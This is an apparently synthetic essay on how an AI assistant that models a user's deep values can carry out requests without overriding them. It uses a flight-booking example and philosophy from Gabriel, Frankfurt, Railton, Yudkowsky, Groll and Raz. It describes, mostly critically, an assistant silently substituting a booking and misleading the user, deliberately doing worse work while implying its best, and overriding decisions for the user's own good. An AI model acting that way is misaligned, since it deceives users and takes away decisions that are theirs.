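# Using knowledge of a person's deep values to carry out their requests without overriding them

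## Requests, intentions and deep values

Anyone who acts on another person's instructions over time learns more about that person than the instructions contain. A good secretary knows which meetings the boss would miss for a school play. AI assistants that remember past conversations and can read a calendar pick up similar knowledge. They can use it to carry out requests better, or to conclude that the person has asked for the wrong thing and do something else. Philosophers, lawyers, doctors and AI researchers have all worked on how to use such knowledge to carry out requests without overriding them, mostly under different names.

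A person tells an AI assistant to book the 6 a.m. flight on Tuesday. The assistant knows from earlier conversations that the person has resolved to protect their sleep and to have breakfast with their child. The flight conflicts with both, because they will have to get up at about 3:30. The right response depends on which of four things the assistant is trying to serve, and these are easy to confuse.

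The *request* is what the traveller says they want done now. The *intention* is what they meant by it, including the immediate purpose it serves, which here might be to reach a client's office by half past eleven. Carrying out the request usually fulfils the intention too. But if the airline has added a long stop and the flight now lands at noon, booking it would satisfy the request and defeat the intention, and hardly anyone would call that good service. Small children see the difference. In the experiments of *When kids know better* (2013), an adult working at a task asked 3-year-olds for objects, some of which did not work. The children were less likely to hand over a useless object than a working one. When the task was to throw objects in the trash, they handed over either kind, so they were not simply favouring things that work. They also warned an adult who was about to use the wrong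 object.

Now suppose the flight runs as advertised and lands at eight. The traveller meant exactly what they said, and the conflict is with their *deep values*: what a person cares about for its own sake and would stand by on reflection. Time with the child is plausibly among them. Sleep probably isn't, since most people want it for what it does for them. Nor is a resolution itself a deep value. It is evidence of one, and sometimes poor evidence, because people also make resolutions to please a spouse. (What makes a value deep, and whether people have stable ones at all, is a matter of dispute.)

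A person's *interests* are what is in fact good for them, whether or not they care about it. The traveller's two resolutions show how interests can conflict with what a person cares about. If the child gets up at half past five, a parent who works late can keep the breakfasts only by giving up sleep. They might stand by that trade after any amount of reflection, even if their doctor objected. Martin, Lin and Olson, in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, tested a simpler version of this conflict with a hundred 5-year-olds. When chocolate would make the recipient sick, the children overrode a request for it if they could give fruit snacks instead, but not if the alternative was carrots. One reading is that they still considered the recipient's tastes, and would protect someone's health only by giving a treat that person might enjoy.

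The assistant can only work from a *value model*, a fallible representation of the traveller's deep values built from what they have said and done. The model may include the breakfast resolution but not the fact that the child is at a grandparent's house this week. Or the traveller may have already decided that the meeting was worth missing breakfast, in which case the assistant would be raising an objection they have answered.

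### Gabriel's six targets

The same distinctions appear in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel, of DeepMind, distinguished six candidates for what such a system should align with. The last column of the table below applies each to the flight.

| Target | Gabriel's definition | What the assistant would do |
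|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "the agent does what I instruct it to do" | Book the 6 a.m., even if it lands after the meeting |
| Expressed intentions | "the agent does what I intend it to do" | Book the 6 a.m. if it serves the purpose of the trip |
| Revealed preferences | "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer" | Look at past bookings and follow the pattern |
| Informed preferences | "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed" | Book what the traveller would choose if they knew every departure and what a short night costs |
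| Interests | "what is best for me, objectively speaking" | Book whatever is best for the traveller's health and life as a whole |
| Values | "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society" | Book whatever is right, counting the child and the client too |

Gabriel finds a problem with every entry. Instructions fail when they are taken too literally, as King Midas's wish was. A program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, but people can base them on bad information or intend harm.

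Revealed preferences are attractive because an assistant can observe behaviour directly. But many different sets of aims fit the same behaviour, a problem researchers call degeneracy. A history of dawn flights fits a traveller who loves mornings, one whose employer pays only for the cheapest fare, and one who keeps breaking a resolution. Past choices also give an assistant little information about emergencies and other rare situations, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, also treats revealed preferences as insufficient.

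Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but not for bad ends. Gabriel notes, drawing on Hume, that someone with full information and sound reasoning about means could still have any end, including self-harm. Appealing to interests deals with self-harm, but something can be in my interest (stealing, say) without my being entitled to it. Gabriel ends up favouring the last entry, in the form of principles that leave people some power to direct the AI and set limits on it from outside, though this has the drawback that somebody has to choose the principles.

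Gabriel uses "values" to mean moral values, so the term doesn't cover the traveller's attachment to breakfast with their child, which is not a theory of what anyone ought to do. That attachment is closer to Gabriel's informed preferences, but it differs from those too, because a preference ranks options, such as one flight over another, and a deep value is one of the reasons for the ranking. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition is too vague to use and proposes that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the compatible point that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values and can stand in for them, but are a poor target in themselves. Usage in the field is looser than this. *Understanding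 the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found values, goals and preferences used interchangeably throughout the literature, so a paper about aligning an AI with someone's values may deal only with their choices.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a more recent document, describes how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and colleagues ask the model to attend to a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Gabriel weighed his alternatives against one another, whereas Askell and colleagues want the model to consider all five together. Autonomy differs from the other four, which an assistant could try to satisfy on someone's behalf. It concerns who gets to decide, so an assistant cannot provide it by correctly guessing what the person wants.

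### "Do What I Mean"

Gabriel observes that following an intention may require a good grasp of the person's preferences and values. How much it requires depends on the request, and the earliest software built on the idea needed none. DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", was an error-correcting facility that Warren Teitelman wrote for a version of the programming language Lisp. Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* dates it to 1970, while Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) dates it to 1968. Teitelman was working one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters. He realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing without knowing what the program was for, and he saw no reason why the computer shouldn't understand it too.

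When DWIM was on and the system found a name it did not recognise, it called a repair routine instead of stopping with an error. The routine compared what the user had typed with a list of words suited to the context. If the only difference was a small slip, such as a doubled letter or two swapped letters, it corrected the word without asking and printed a message reporting the change. Otherwise it offered the closest word and waited for approval. If the user didn't respond, it eventually accepted or rejected the correction based on how close the match was. By Teitelman's account, an UNDO command was added in the same year.

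The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp manual limits the facility to errors that another programmer could fix "without any information about the purpose of the program". DWIM therefore modeled the request but not the person's goals, so it could detect a mistyped command but could not judge whether the program was worth writing. It made and reported a correction when the correction was nearly certain, and asked when it was less certain, which was still a sensible policy for a system that could guess wrong. Teitelman concedes that some users reviled DWIM anyway.

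*Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, extends the phrase to far more capable systems and ranks them by how well they understand what the user wants. Its example is an order to cure cancer. At the lowest level, the system understands nothing of human intentions, and the user has to veto plans that remove the tumour and kill the patient. At the next level, it knows in a general way that people care about health. It then models what the user believes, and reports where it expects a result that the user does not. Above that, it predicts the user's preferences with a psychological model, and at the level after, it can notice that some further fact might change the user's mind. At the highest level, the system does what the user would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as the system.

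The flight belongs on the second-highest level if the traveller doesn't know that an 8:30 departure would also get them to the meeting. Arbital says that in such cases, unless people trust the model a great deal, the system should warn the user rather than act on the answer it imagines the user would have given. The article also warns that people stop checking the guesses when they are nearly always right, and may do so when the system is right 99% of the time but the stakes call for 99.999999%. The article's concern is catastrophes, and one wrong flight in a hundred is bearable, but a traveller who no longer reads confirmations won't discover a wrong guess until they get to the airport.

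### Uses of a value model

An assistant can use a value model in at least eight ways, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

1. Settling an ambiguity. Two flights leave at 6 a.m., from different airports. The assistant takes the one nearer home, because it allows more sleep.
2. Filling a gap. The traveller asked for a return ticket and named no time for the journey back. The assistant picks the evening flight, so that they are home for breakfast on Wednesday.
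3. Choosing among means. Asked to arrange the trip to the airport as well, it orders a taxi, since the bus would mean getting up at three.
4. Asking. Before it books, it checks whether the traveller had remembered the breakfast.
5. Warning. It points out what the flight will cost in sleep, then books it as asked.
6. Proposing an alternative. It mentions the 8:30 and leaves the choice open.
7. Declining. It tells the traveller that it will not make the booking.
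8. Silently substituting. It books the 8:30 and lets the traveller believe that they are on the 6 a.m.

In the first three cases, the assistant uses the value model to decide only what the traveller left open, and the traveller still flies at six. The risk is that an assistant sees gaps where there are none and reads "6 a.m." as a loose way of saying "early". Askell and colleagues want requests "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content changed. They also think a model fixing one bug should point out others it notices, since the person presumably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them.

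An assistant that asks, warns or proposes uses its model of the traveller's values to inform the decision but leaves the decision to the traveller. Questions are most useful where a wrong guess would do damage. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It recommends working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking. But Askell and colleagues count needless questions on simple tasks as a fault, and an assistant that queried every early flight would soon have the traveller justifying their schedule. A warning or proposal leaves the decision with the traveller only if it is accurate, since falsely saying that the 6 a.m. flight is often late would steer them, and only if the assistant drops the subject once it has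 an answer.

Declining differs in kind from the options after it on the list because it leaves the decision with the person. A traveller who hears "no" has lost a helper, but they know they have no ticket and can buy one themselves in five minutes. Substitution takes the decision away, and if the assistant doesn't mention it, the traveller finds out too late to fix it. To *override* someone is to do something other than what they decided because you think it serves them better. By that definition, an assistant that books the 8:30 and says so has also overridden the traveller, though the traveller can still undo it if the earlier plane has seats. The opposite is *deference*, leaving the decision with the person even when the value model ranks another choice higher.

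The difference between declining a request and overriding it depends partly on candour. Askell and colleagues allow a model to refuse all or part of a task without giving its reasons, as long as it is open about refusing, which they call being a "transparent conscientious objector". They rule out deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is the best available. An assistant that pretends to search and then reports that the 6 a.m. flight is full has therefore not declined in their sense. The difference also depends on whether the traveller can book another way. If the assistant controls the only company account, or refuses at midnight when nobody else can issue a ticket, refusing limits the traveller nearly as much as substituting another flight would. An open refusal can still be meddling. When a choice concerns a person's own life, Askell and colleagues prefer a model to voice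 its concern and then respect the decision. Whether refusing the flight for the traveller's own good would be paternalistic depends on how paternalism is defined, which philosophers dispute.

A natural rule is that the assistant may use the value model to decide whatever the person left open, but only to inform them about what they have settled. This works for the 6 a.m. flight, because the traveller named it. The rule gives much less guidance if they say "sort out Tuesday for me", which leaves almost everything open. It is also hard to apply if the traveller made the resolution about sleep precisely because they know what they are like when a client calls. The same person has then made two conflicting decisions, and the assistant can carry out only one of them.

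## What deep values are and whether people have stable ones

The traveller who resolved to have breakfast with their child and then asked for the 6 a.m. flight wanted two conflicting things. A value model has to either treat one of them as closer to what the traveller really cares about or represent the conflict. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in relation to addicts and weak-willed people, but their answers apply to this case too.

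### Wanting and valuing

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1971 article, summarised in Pomona College's teaching notes, that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting to smoke is a first-order desire, and wanting to have that desire is a second-order one. Frankfurt cares most about "second-order volitions", which are wishes for a particular desire to move you to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but doesn't want to take the drug, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing to act on a different desire, and can meaningfully claim to be moved by a force other than their own. An addict whom Frankfurt calls a wanton feels the same craving but has no view about whether it should move them to act.

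The wording of the traveller's request doesn't show whether they identify with it. They may have asked for the 6 a.m. while wishing they could say no to clients, in which case they resemble the unwilling addict and identify with the desire for the breakfast instead. Or they may like being someone who gets up at half past three for a client, as some people do, in which case the request is fully their own.

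Gary Watson thought Frankfurt had picked the wrong feature. A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders" (Watson, 1975, *Free Agency*). The traveller's wish to be the sort of parent who is home for breakfast might come from a remark by their mother-in-law, and they might not care whether it prevails. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and replied that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing decisively to one desire. Watson calls that arbitrary. And if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, without forming desires about desires.

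Watson himself distinguishes valuing something from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the opponent's face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even a small value that other things outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good life. These values and the person's beliefs together produce judgments about what to do, all things considered. The considerations that move the person to act form a separate set, and may not match those judgments. A strong desire can even change someone's judgment while it lasts, so that they sincerely call something worthwhile that they would reject before and after. Guilt is also an unreliable guide to what a person values. In Watson's example, someone whose upbringing makes them feel that divorce is wrong goes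 on feeling this after they have stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

This suggests that an assistant should compare what the traveller asks for late at night, just after a client has called, with what they say on a quiet Sunday. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Watson's considered judgments concern what to do "in these circumstances", and someone who treasures those breakfasts may coolly judge that this client comes first on this Tuesday. So a request can break a general resolution and still come from the person's values. Whether the traveller values taking the flight or only wants to take it depends on their reason, which they seldom include in the request. Watson also admits that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good life, and that one person's outlook may contain tensions that nothing resolves.

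### The fully informed self

Frankfurt and Watson take people as they are, including their false beliefs. The traveller may have thought the matter over calmly and still not know that the 8:30 would get them to the meeting. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, adds the missing information. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage, in which Railton imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's psychology, circumstances and history. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

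The last step matters because A+ has to advise someone who lacks what A+ knows. A+ knows every timetable by heart and has no use for one, so if A's good were whatever A+ wanted for A+, looking up the departures would do the traveller no good, which is absurd. As Zhuang notes in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton's term for what A+ would recommend to A is A's "objective interests". The traveller may not care about these interests yet, but they still depend on what the traveller would want if they knew more.

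Railton's test is easy to apply to the flight because the only missing information is one line in a timetable. A+ knows about the 8:30 and how a short night affects the traveller, and would presumably want them to take the later plane. But if the traveller has to choose between a job that means ten years of dawn flights and one that means ten years at home, A+ has to compare two lives. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this cannot be done.

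Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of what matters about a life can be learned only by living it, so A+ would have to live both lives. If A+ lives them one after the other, the second is no longer the life the traveller would have had, because A+ remembers the first. For example, someone who remembers raising three children cannot find out what it is like to be a nervous new parent. If A+ forgets each life before starting the next, A+ judges each one without knowing the other. These judgments may conflict, and the theory has no agreed way of combining them.

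Connie Rosati's objection, published in 1995, would still apply even if A+ could make the comparison. According to Norlin (1995), Rosati holds that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. An A+ who remembers a thousand lives might find breakfast with one particular child dull, and the traveller could reasonably ask why that opinion should count. Rosati also argues that the theory leaves no proper room for questions about what kind of person to be, since it identifies people with the motives they have now. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives, so A+ would start out with them. This reply helps as long as A+ still holds those ideals after becoming fully informed.

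Sobel's argument can be answered in part. Gwern points out that it works only if the informed self must be infallible, a standard nobody applies to other moral theories. A commenter on the post observes that nobody needs to live through both to know that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by baboons. Another suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and some the other, the two lives may simply be incomparable. A good theory can leave such cases unsettled, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't classify every head as bald or not bald. This last reply seems right, but it means that for some of the largest choices in a person's life, a value model would have no correct answer to find.

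There is also a puzzle about why anyone should consult an informed self. A comment under Gwern's post quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who compares consulting one to keeping a watch's battery charged. People do that because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch read, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if a person's good depends on what they want, and their wants don't track anything independent of them, it is unclear what improving the person would achieve. One possible answer is that people already want their mistakes corrected. The traveller, for example, asked for the 6 a.m. to get to a meeting, so they would presumably want to know if it wouldn't get them there.

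### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the same thought in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A and his *volition* is for box B. A helper who knows this could advise Fred to change his mind, let him look inside, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or leave him to learn from the mistake. These options differ a great deal in how much of the decision they leave to Fred, and knowing his volition isn't enough to choose between them.

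The essay is mainly about what a superintelligent AI should be built to do. Yudkowsky proposes that it act on the combined volition of humankind, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish we were, and had grown up farther together. Only the parts on which people's extrapolated wishes agree would have much influence. The extrapolation can also do much more than fill in missing facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the decision if he hated less. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

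In this design, extrapolated wishes guide the outcome, and stated wishes are evidence of them. A person's present decision still counts for something, but it can be outweighed if their future self would predictably "shriek in horror". Yudkowsky defends the design by arguing that programmers who wrote their own moral principles into the system would leave out most of what people care about and make the errors of their own time permanent. He adds that programmers have no claim to a bigger say than anyone else, and that if the AI served their views, other people would have a motive to fight over who got to write it. Direct votes could take over once people knew enough for their decisions to match their extrapolated wishes.

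Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, *spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. When spread and muddle are too high, a young system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely. It should also be easier for distant selves to forbid something than to require it. An 80% chance that our remote successors will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow might be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not a reason to fill anyone's life with them. If people's volitions turned out to oppose acting on volitions at all, the system would replace itself or stop. Yudkowsky also considers adding a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He leaves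 this undecided, because even a good future would contain something that would horrify the judge, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800.

Partway through the essay, Yudkowsky weakens these safeguards. He reclassifies the rules about agreement and influence as features of a pleasant world that people might choose later, and says only that they "might make an appearance" in the initial design.

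His advice to human helpers is far more restrained. They should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, since people are bad at it and too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, mentions that Yudkowsky's most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He doesn't apply this restraint to machines of unlimited power. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him about a fatal wish and then grants it.

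An assistant that books flights is in the friend's position. It can guess wrong, as friends do, and an unwanted early start does little harm. Yudkowsky's measure of distance is useful here even to someone who rejects the rest of the design. If the traveller would readily agree to the 8:30 once they heard of it, the assistant can tell them in a sentence and gains almost nothing by silently acting on its guess. If they would agree only after years of regret, the assistant can make its case, but it should not book the flight just because their future self would want it.

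### Is there anything underneath?

Everything so far assumes that removing a person's mistakes would reveal a definite set of wishes. Economists have made a more exact version of this assumption, that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, but experiments keep finding that preferences change with context. Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

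Two of the experiments they discuss show why it is hard to say what would count as an error. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave another group the mug first and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, yet the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Read and van Leeuwen had workers pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who picked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to want something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. In both cases, people seem to form a preference when they are asked for it, and the circumstances in which they are asked affect their answer. We can't tell from the results whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, even though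 the difference looks irrational.

Infante and colleagues then imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. (The cafeteria comes from Sunstein and Thaler's case for "nudging" people towards better choices.) SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a vast and reliable memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there is no known way to calculate from those facts which he should choose, and the comparison may have no answer. He still feels Joe's pull towards the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he gives in to it. If being truly rational required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to make up a ranking, which would not reveal a preference Joe already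 had.

Defenders of purification can best reply by giving up the hidden agent. They can define purified preferences as the ones that would make a person's attitudes fit together, whether or not anyone already has them. This is a respectable idea and avoids the bad psychology, but a set of attitudes can usually be made to fit together in more than one way. Leonard Savage, who wrote the axioms of the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, found this out by considering four imaginary lotteries. In each, one of a hundred tickets is drawn, and the prizes are as follows:

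| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. That combination violates his own theory. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles, so they should not affect the choice. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Let u be how much a prize is worth to the person, with u($0) = 0. Preferring Gamble 1 then means that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000), while preferring Gamble 4 means that it is smaller.

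Savage had to give up one of his two preferences, and the theory doesn't determine which. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, found that he would not, and switched to Gamble 3. He described this as correcting an error. Infante and colleagues answer that he had used a third comparison to settle the other two, and that a different sequence of reflections might have led him to a different choice. Savage said he still felt drawn to his original choices, so it seems more accurate to say that he decided what to prefer than that he corrected an error.

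The critique has limits. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. For example, people often buy electricity or gas from a supplier that charges more for exactly the same thing, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. The experiments also concern mugs, snacks and imaginary fortunes, and they don't show that a parent's attachment to a child depends on how someone words the question. Even Joe likes cake and wants to be healthy wherever the cake is placed, though he has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

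### Reasons without a ranking

That distinction matters because deep values are the reasons behind a person's rankings, and those reasons can be stable even when the rankings change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that researchers stop taking expected utility theory for granted, and that AI systems learn to distinguish judging something good of its kind from judging it best all things considered. The 6 a.m. flight can be excellent as a business flight but a poor choice once the rest of the traveler's Tuesday is considered. A record of preferences that doesn't separate these two judgments will mislead whoever relies on it.

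*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further, arguing that preferences mix people's values with other signals, so a system built on them can mistake an addiction for something its user cares about. It proposes "thick models of value" that would represent such differences from the start. In one of its examples, an assistant asked about health works out that the user means "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible. The proposal is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. It also leaves a gap between knowing a person's values and choosing what to do. An assistant may know for certain that the traveller cares about both the child and the client, but somebody still has to decide which comes first this week.

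A model can always be made to produce an answer, even from inconsistent data. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor may reasonably adjust the answers until they fit a usable model. They call this regularisation, and they don't object to it as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred. A value model that ranks the 8:30 above the 6 a.m. may be doing no more than this, but the assistant, unlike the doctor, can ask the traveller.

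If the traveller's values don't settle the matter, an assistant that overrides their choice loses its best justification, that they wanted the 8:30 deep down. As with Savage, choosing the 6 a.m. helps to settle what the traveller prefers. It isn't a report about their values that the assistant could show to be false. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices depend on context might still want those who act for them to respect those choices.

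Indeterminacy also complicates deference, because if people form their preferences when asked, the assistant helps shape them. It can describe the 6 a.m. departure as losing a breakfast or as gaining two and a half hours in the client's city, and the mug experiment suggests that the wording could change the traveller's answer. An assistant that steers the traveller to a choice and then carries it out has hardly deferred to them. It does better to describe the gain and the loss together, and to make it easy for the traveller to change their mind in the morning.

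Some questions about what a person wants do have definite answers. Yudkowsky notes that Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never seen a paperclip, still would not want the solar system turned into paperclips. Similarly, if two sites sell the same seat at different prices, the assistant can buy the cheaper one without asking. Sometimes the 8:30 will be better by every standard the traveller holds, and they will still choose the 6 a.m. after hearing all about the 8:30. The assistant can't then justify booking the 6 a.m. by appealing to gaps in their values. If it should book the 6 a.m. anyway, the reason has to be that the decision is theirs.

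## Why a person's decision counts, and when overriding it is paternalism

Suppose the traveller has heard all about the 8:30, cares about sleep and breakfast as much as ever, and still asks for the 6 a.m. There is a serious case for booking the later flight anyway. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives the simplest form of it: if you can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. For an assistant with a value model, the argument goes like this:

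1. A person's deep values matter more to them than a passing request does.
2. An assistant sometimes knows better than the person what would serve those values.
3. A good helper does whatever best serves the deep values of the person it is helping.
4. So a good assistant will sometimes override a request.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises. The first premise makes the third plausible, because it would be odd for a helper to put what matters less to a person ahead of what matters more.

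### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of the traveller over a whole life, since they would sooner give up early flights for good than breakfast with their child. But Tuesday's flight means missing only one breakfast out of perhaps two hundred that year. The assistant has to compare two ways of spending that morning, whereas the premise compares a value with a request. The premise also leaves out that most people care about running their own lives. A traveller who learned that an assistant had been changing their bookings for a year without telling them might be furious, even if every change had been an improvement.

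An assistant can sometimes choose better than the traveller, for example because it has read the whole timetable. But it will consider overriding the traveller only when its model disagrees with them, so it needs to be able to tell in which of those disagreements the model is right. Suppose there are two flights, one of them better by the traveller's own values, and the traveller picks the better one 90% of the time and the model 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model is right and the traveller wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of bookings, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The model is therefore right in only 68% of the disagreements (9.5 out of 14). If the traveller is also right 95% of the time, that falls to half. The model will do better than this if the traveller errs for reasons it can detect, such as tiredness, and worse if the traveller has information it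 can't get, such as where the child is staying this week.

If the traveller still disagrees after the assistant has told them what it knows, the assistant can no longer justify overriding them by pointing to a fact they lack. It would have to claim that it weighs the facts better than they do. That is a much bolder claim, and knowing the timetable is not evidence for it.

The argument depends most on its third premise, that the traveller's decision is evidence of what would serve them and that a helper should set it aside when better evidence turns up. The alternative is that the decision limits what a helper may do, even when the helper has better evidence.

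### A will that settles the matter

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) uses hospital cases to defend a view of this second kind. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the operation carries little risk and would do him a lot of good, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor may try to change Bob's mind but must not operate.

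Groll thinks the problem with operating is more that Bob's will would have no part in the decision than that operating would go against it. Imagine that Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest has no wish for her to oppose, because it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this. Yet he would be upset to find out, and she seems to have treated him high-handedly. Or imagine that Ernest badly wants the help but hasn't yet asked, and Sabina pays without considering what he wants. She does as he wishes, but only by luck. In both cases her mistake is that she gives his will no part in settling what she does.

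A person's will can settle a decision in two ways. Groll distinguishes them using the case of Carl, who needs the same operation and refuses it just as firmly. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies about his doctor. He has never been able to make medical decisions, so someone else has to decide for him. His wishes still matter, because forcing treatment on him might do more harm than good, especially if the treatment, like dialysis, needs his continued cooperation. It may also be good for Carl to shape his own life as far as he can. If these considerations outweigh everything else, Carl's will is *substantially decisive*, meaning that it determines the outcome when someone else weighs up what is good for him.

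Bob's will is *structurally decisive*. His refusal works like an order that only he can give, and the doctor must leave Bob's own good out of the deliberation instead of weighing it against the refusal. Groll contrasts this with expert testimony. An expert's assertion gives you no reason to believe a claim you know is false, but someone's demand can give you a reason to comply even when you know that complying will do no good.

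So a doctor can do what Bob wants, because he wants it, and still fail to respect him. Suppose she weighs his refusal alongside his other interests, finds it decisive, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could fairly object that the decision wasn't hers to make.

One natural design for an assistant makes the doctor's mistake. The developers add autonomy to the value model as one more thing the traveller cares about, so that every override carries a penalty, and the assistant takes whichever action scores best. It usually books the 6 a.m. flight as asked. But if the flight clashes with the child's birthday instead of an ordinary breakfast, the penalty may be too small to prevent an override. With a bigger penalty, the assistant would still override the request if the clash were serious enough. Such an assistant may look deferential for months, although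 it has been treating the traveller like Carl all along.

A helper still doesn't have to do whatever it is told. Bob can refuse an operation, but he can't necessarily demand one, because the doctor may have reasons against it that have nothing to do with his good. On one account that Groll considers, he can demand that she not turn him down merely for his own sake. Similarly, once the traveller has decided, the helper should stop weighing the traveller's own sleep, but it should still weigh the law, the employer's travel budget and the child's interests. The third premise is therefore false as it stands, because a good helper serves a person's deep values only within the limits of what that person has decided.

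### Authority for the better judge

Groll takes the idea of a reason that excludes other reasons from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain what it is to be under an authority. But Raz's theory of who has authority could favour the assistant. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is known as the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people under it.

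Its central claim is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes in full. The normal way to show that one person has authority over a second is to show that the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first's directives as binding, and trying to follow them, than by acting on those reasons directly. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out two further conditions. One is the dependence condition, which requires the directives to come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the subject's reasons. An assistant with a good value model seems well suited to the role, because it works from the traveller's own reasons and the traveller would probably do better to follow it without argument on connections, fares and when to leave for the airport. Drivers already follow satellite navigation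 in this way, mostly to their advantage.

Raz's independence condition limits authority to matters on which it is more important to get the answer right than to decide for oneself. Kirby explains that its main purpose is to protect autonomy, which for Raz means that people are "part creators of their own moral world". People partly define what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. A traveller torn between a client and a child is doing some of this defining, so they would lose something even if someone else gave them the correct answer. For most people, choosing between two connections in Frankfurt doesn't matter in this way. Raz's theory therefore gives an assistant the most authority over logistics and the least over conflicts between deep values, where an assistant that models the person's values would be most likely to intervene.

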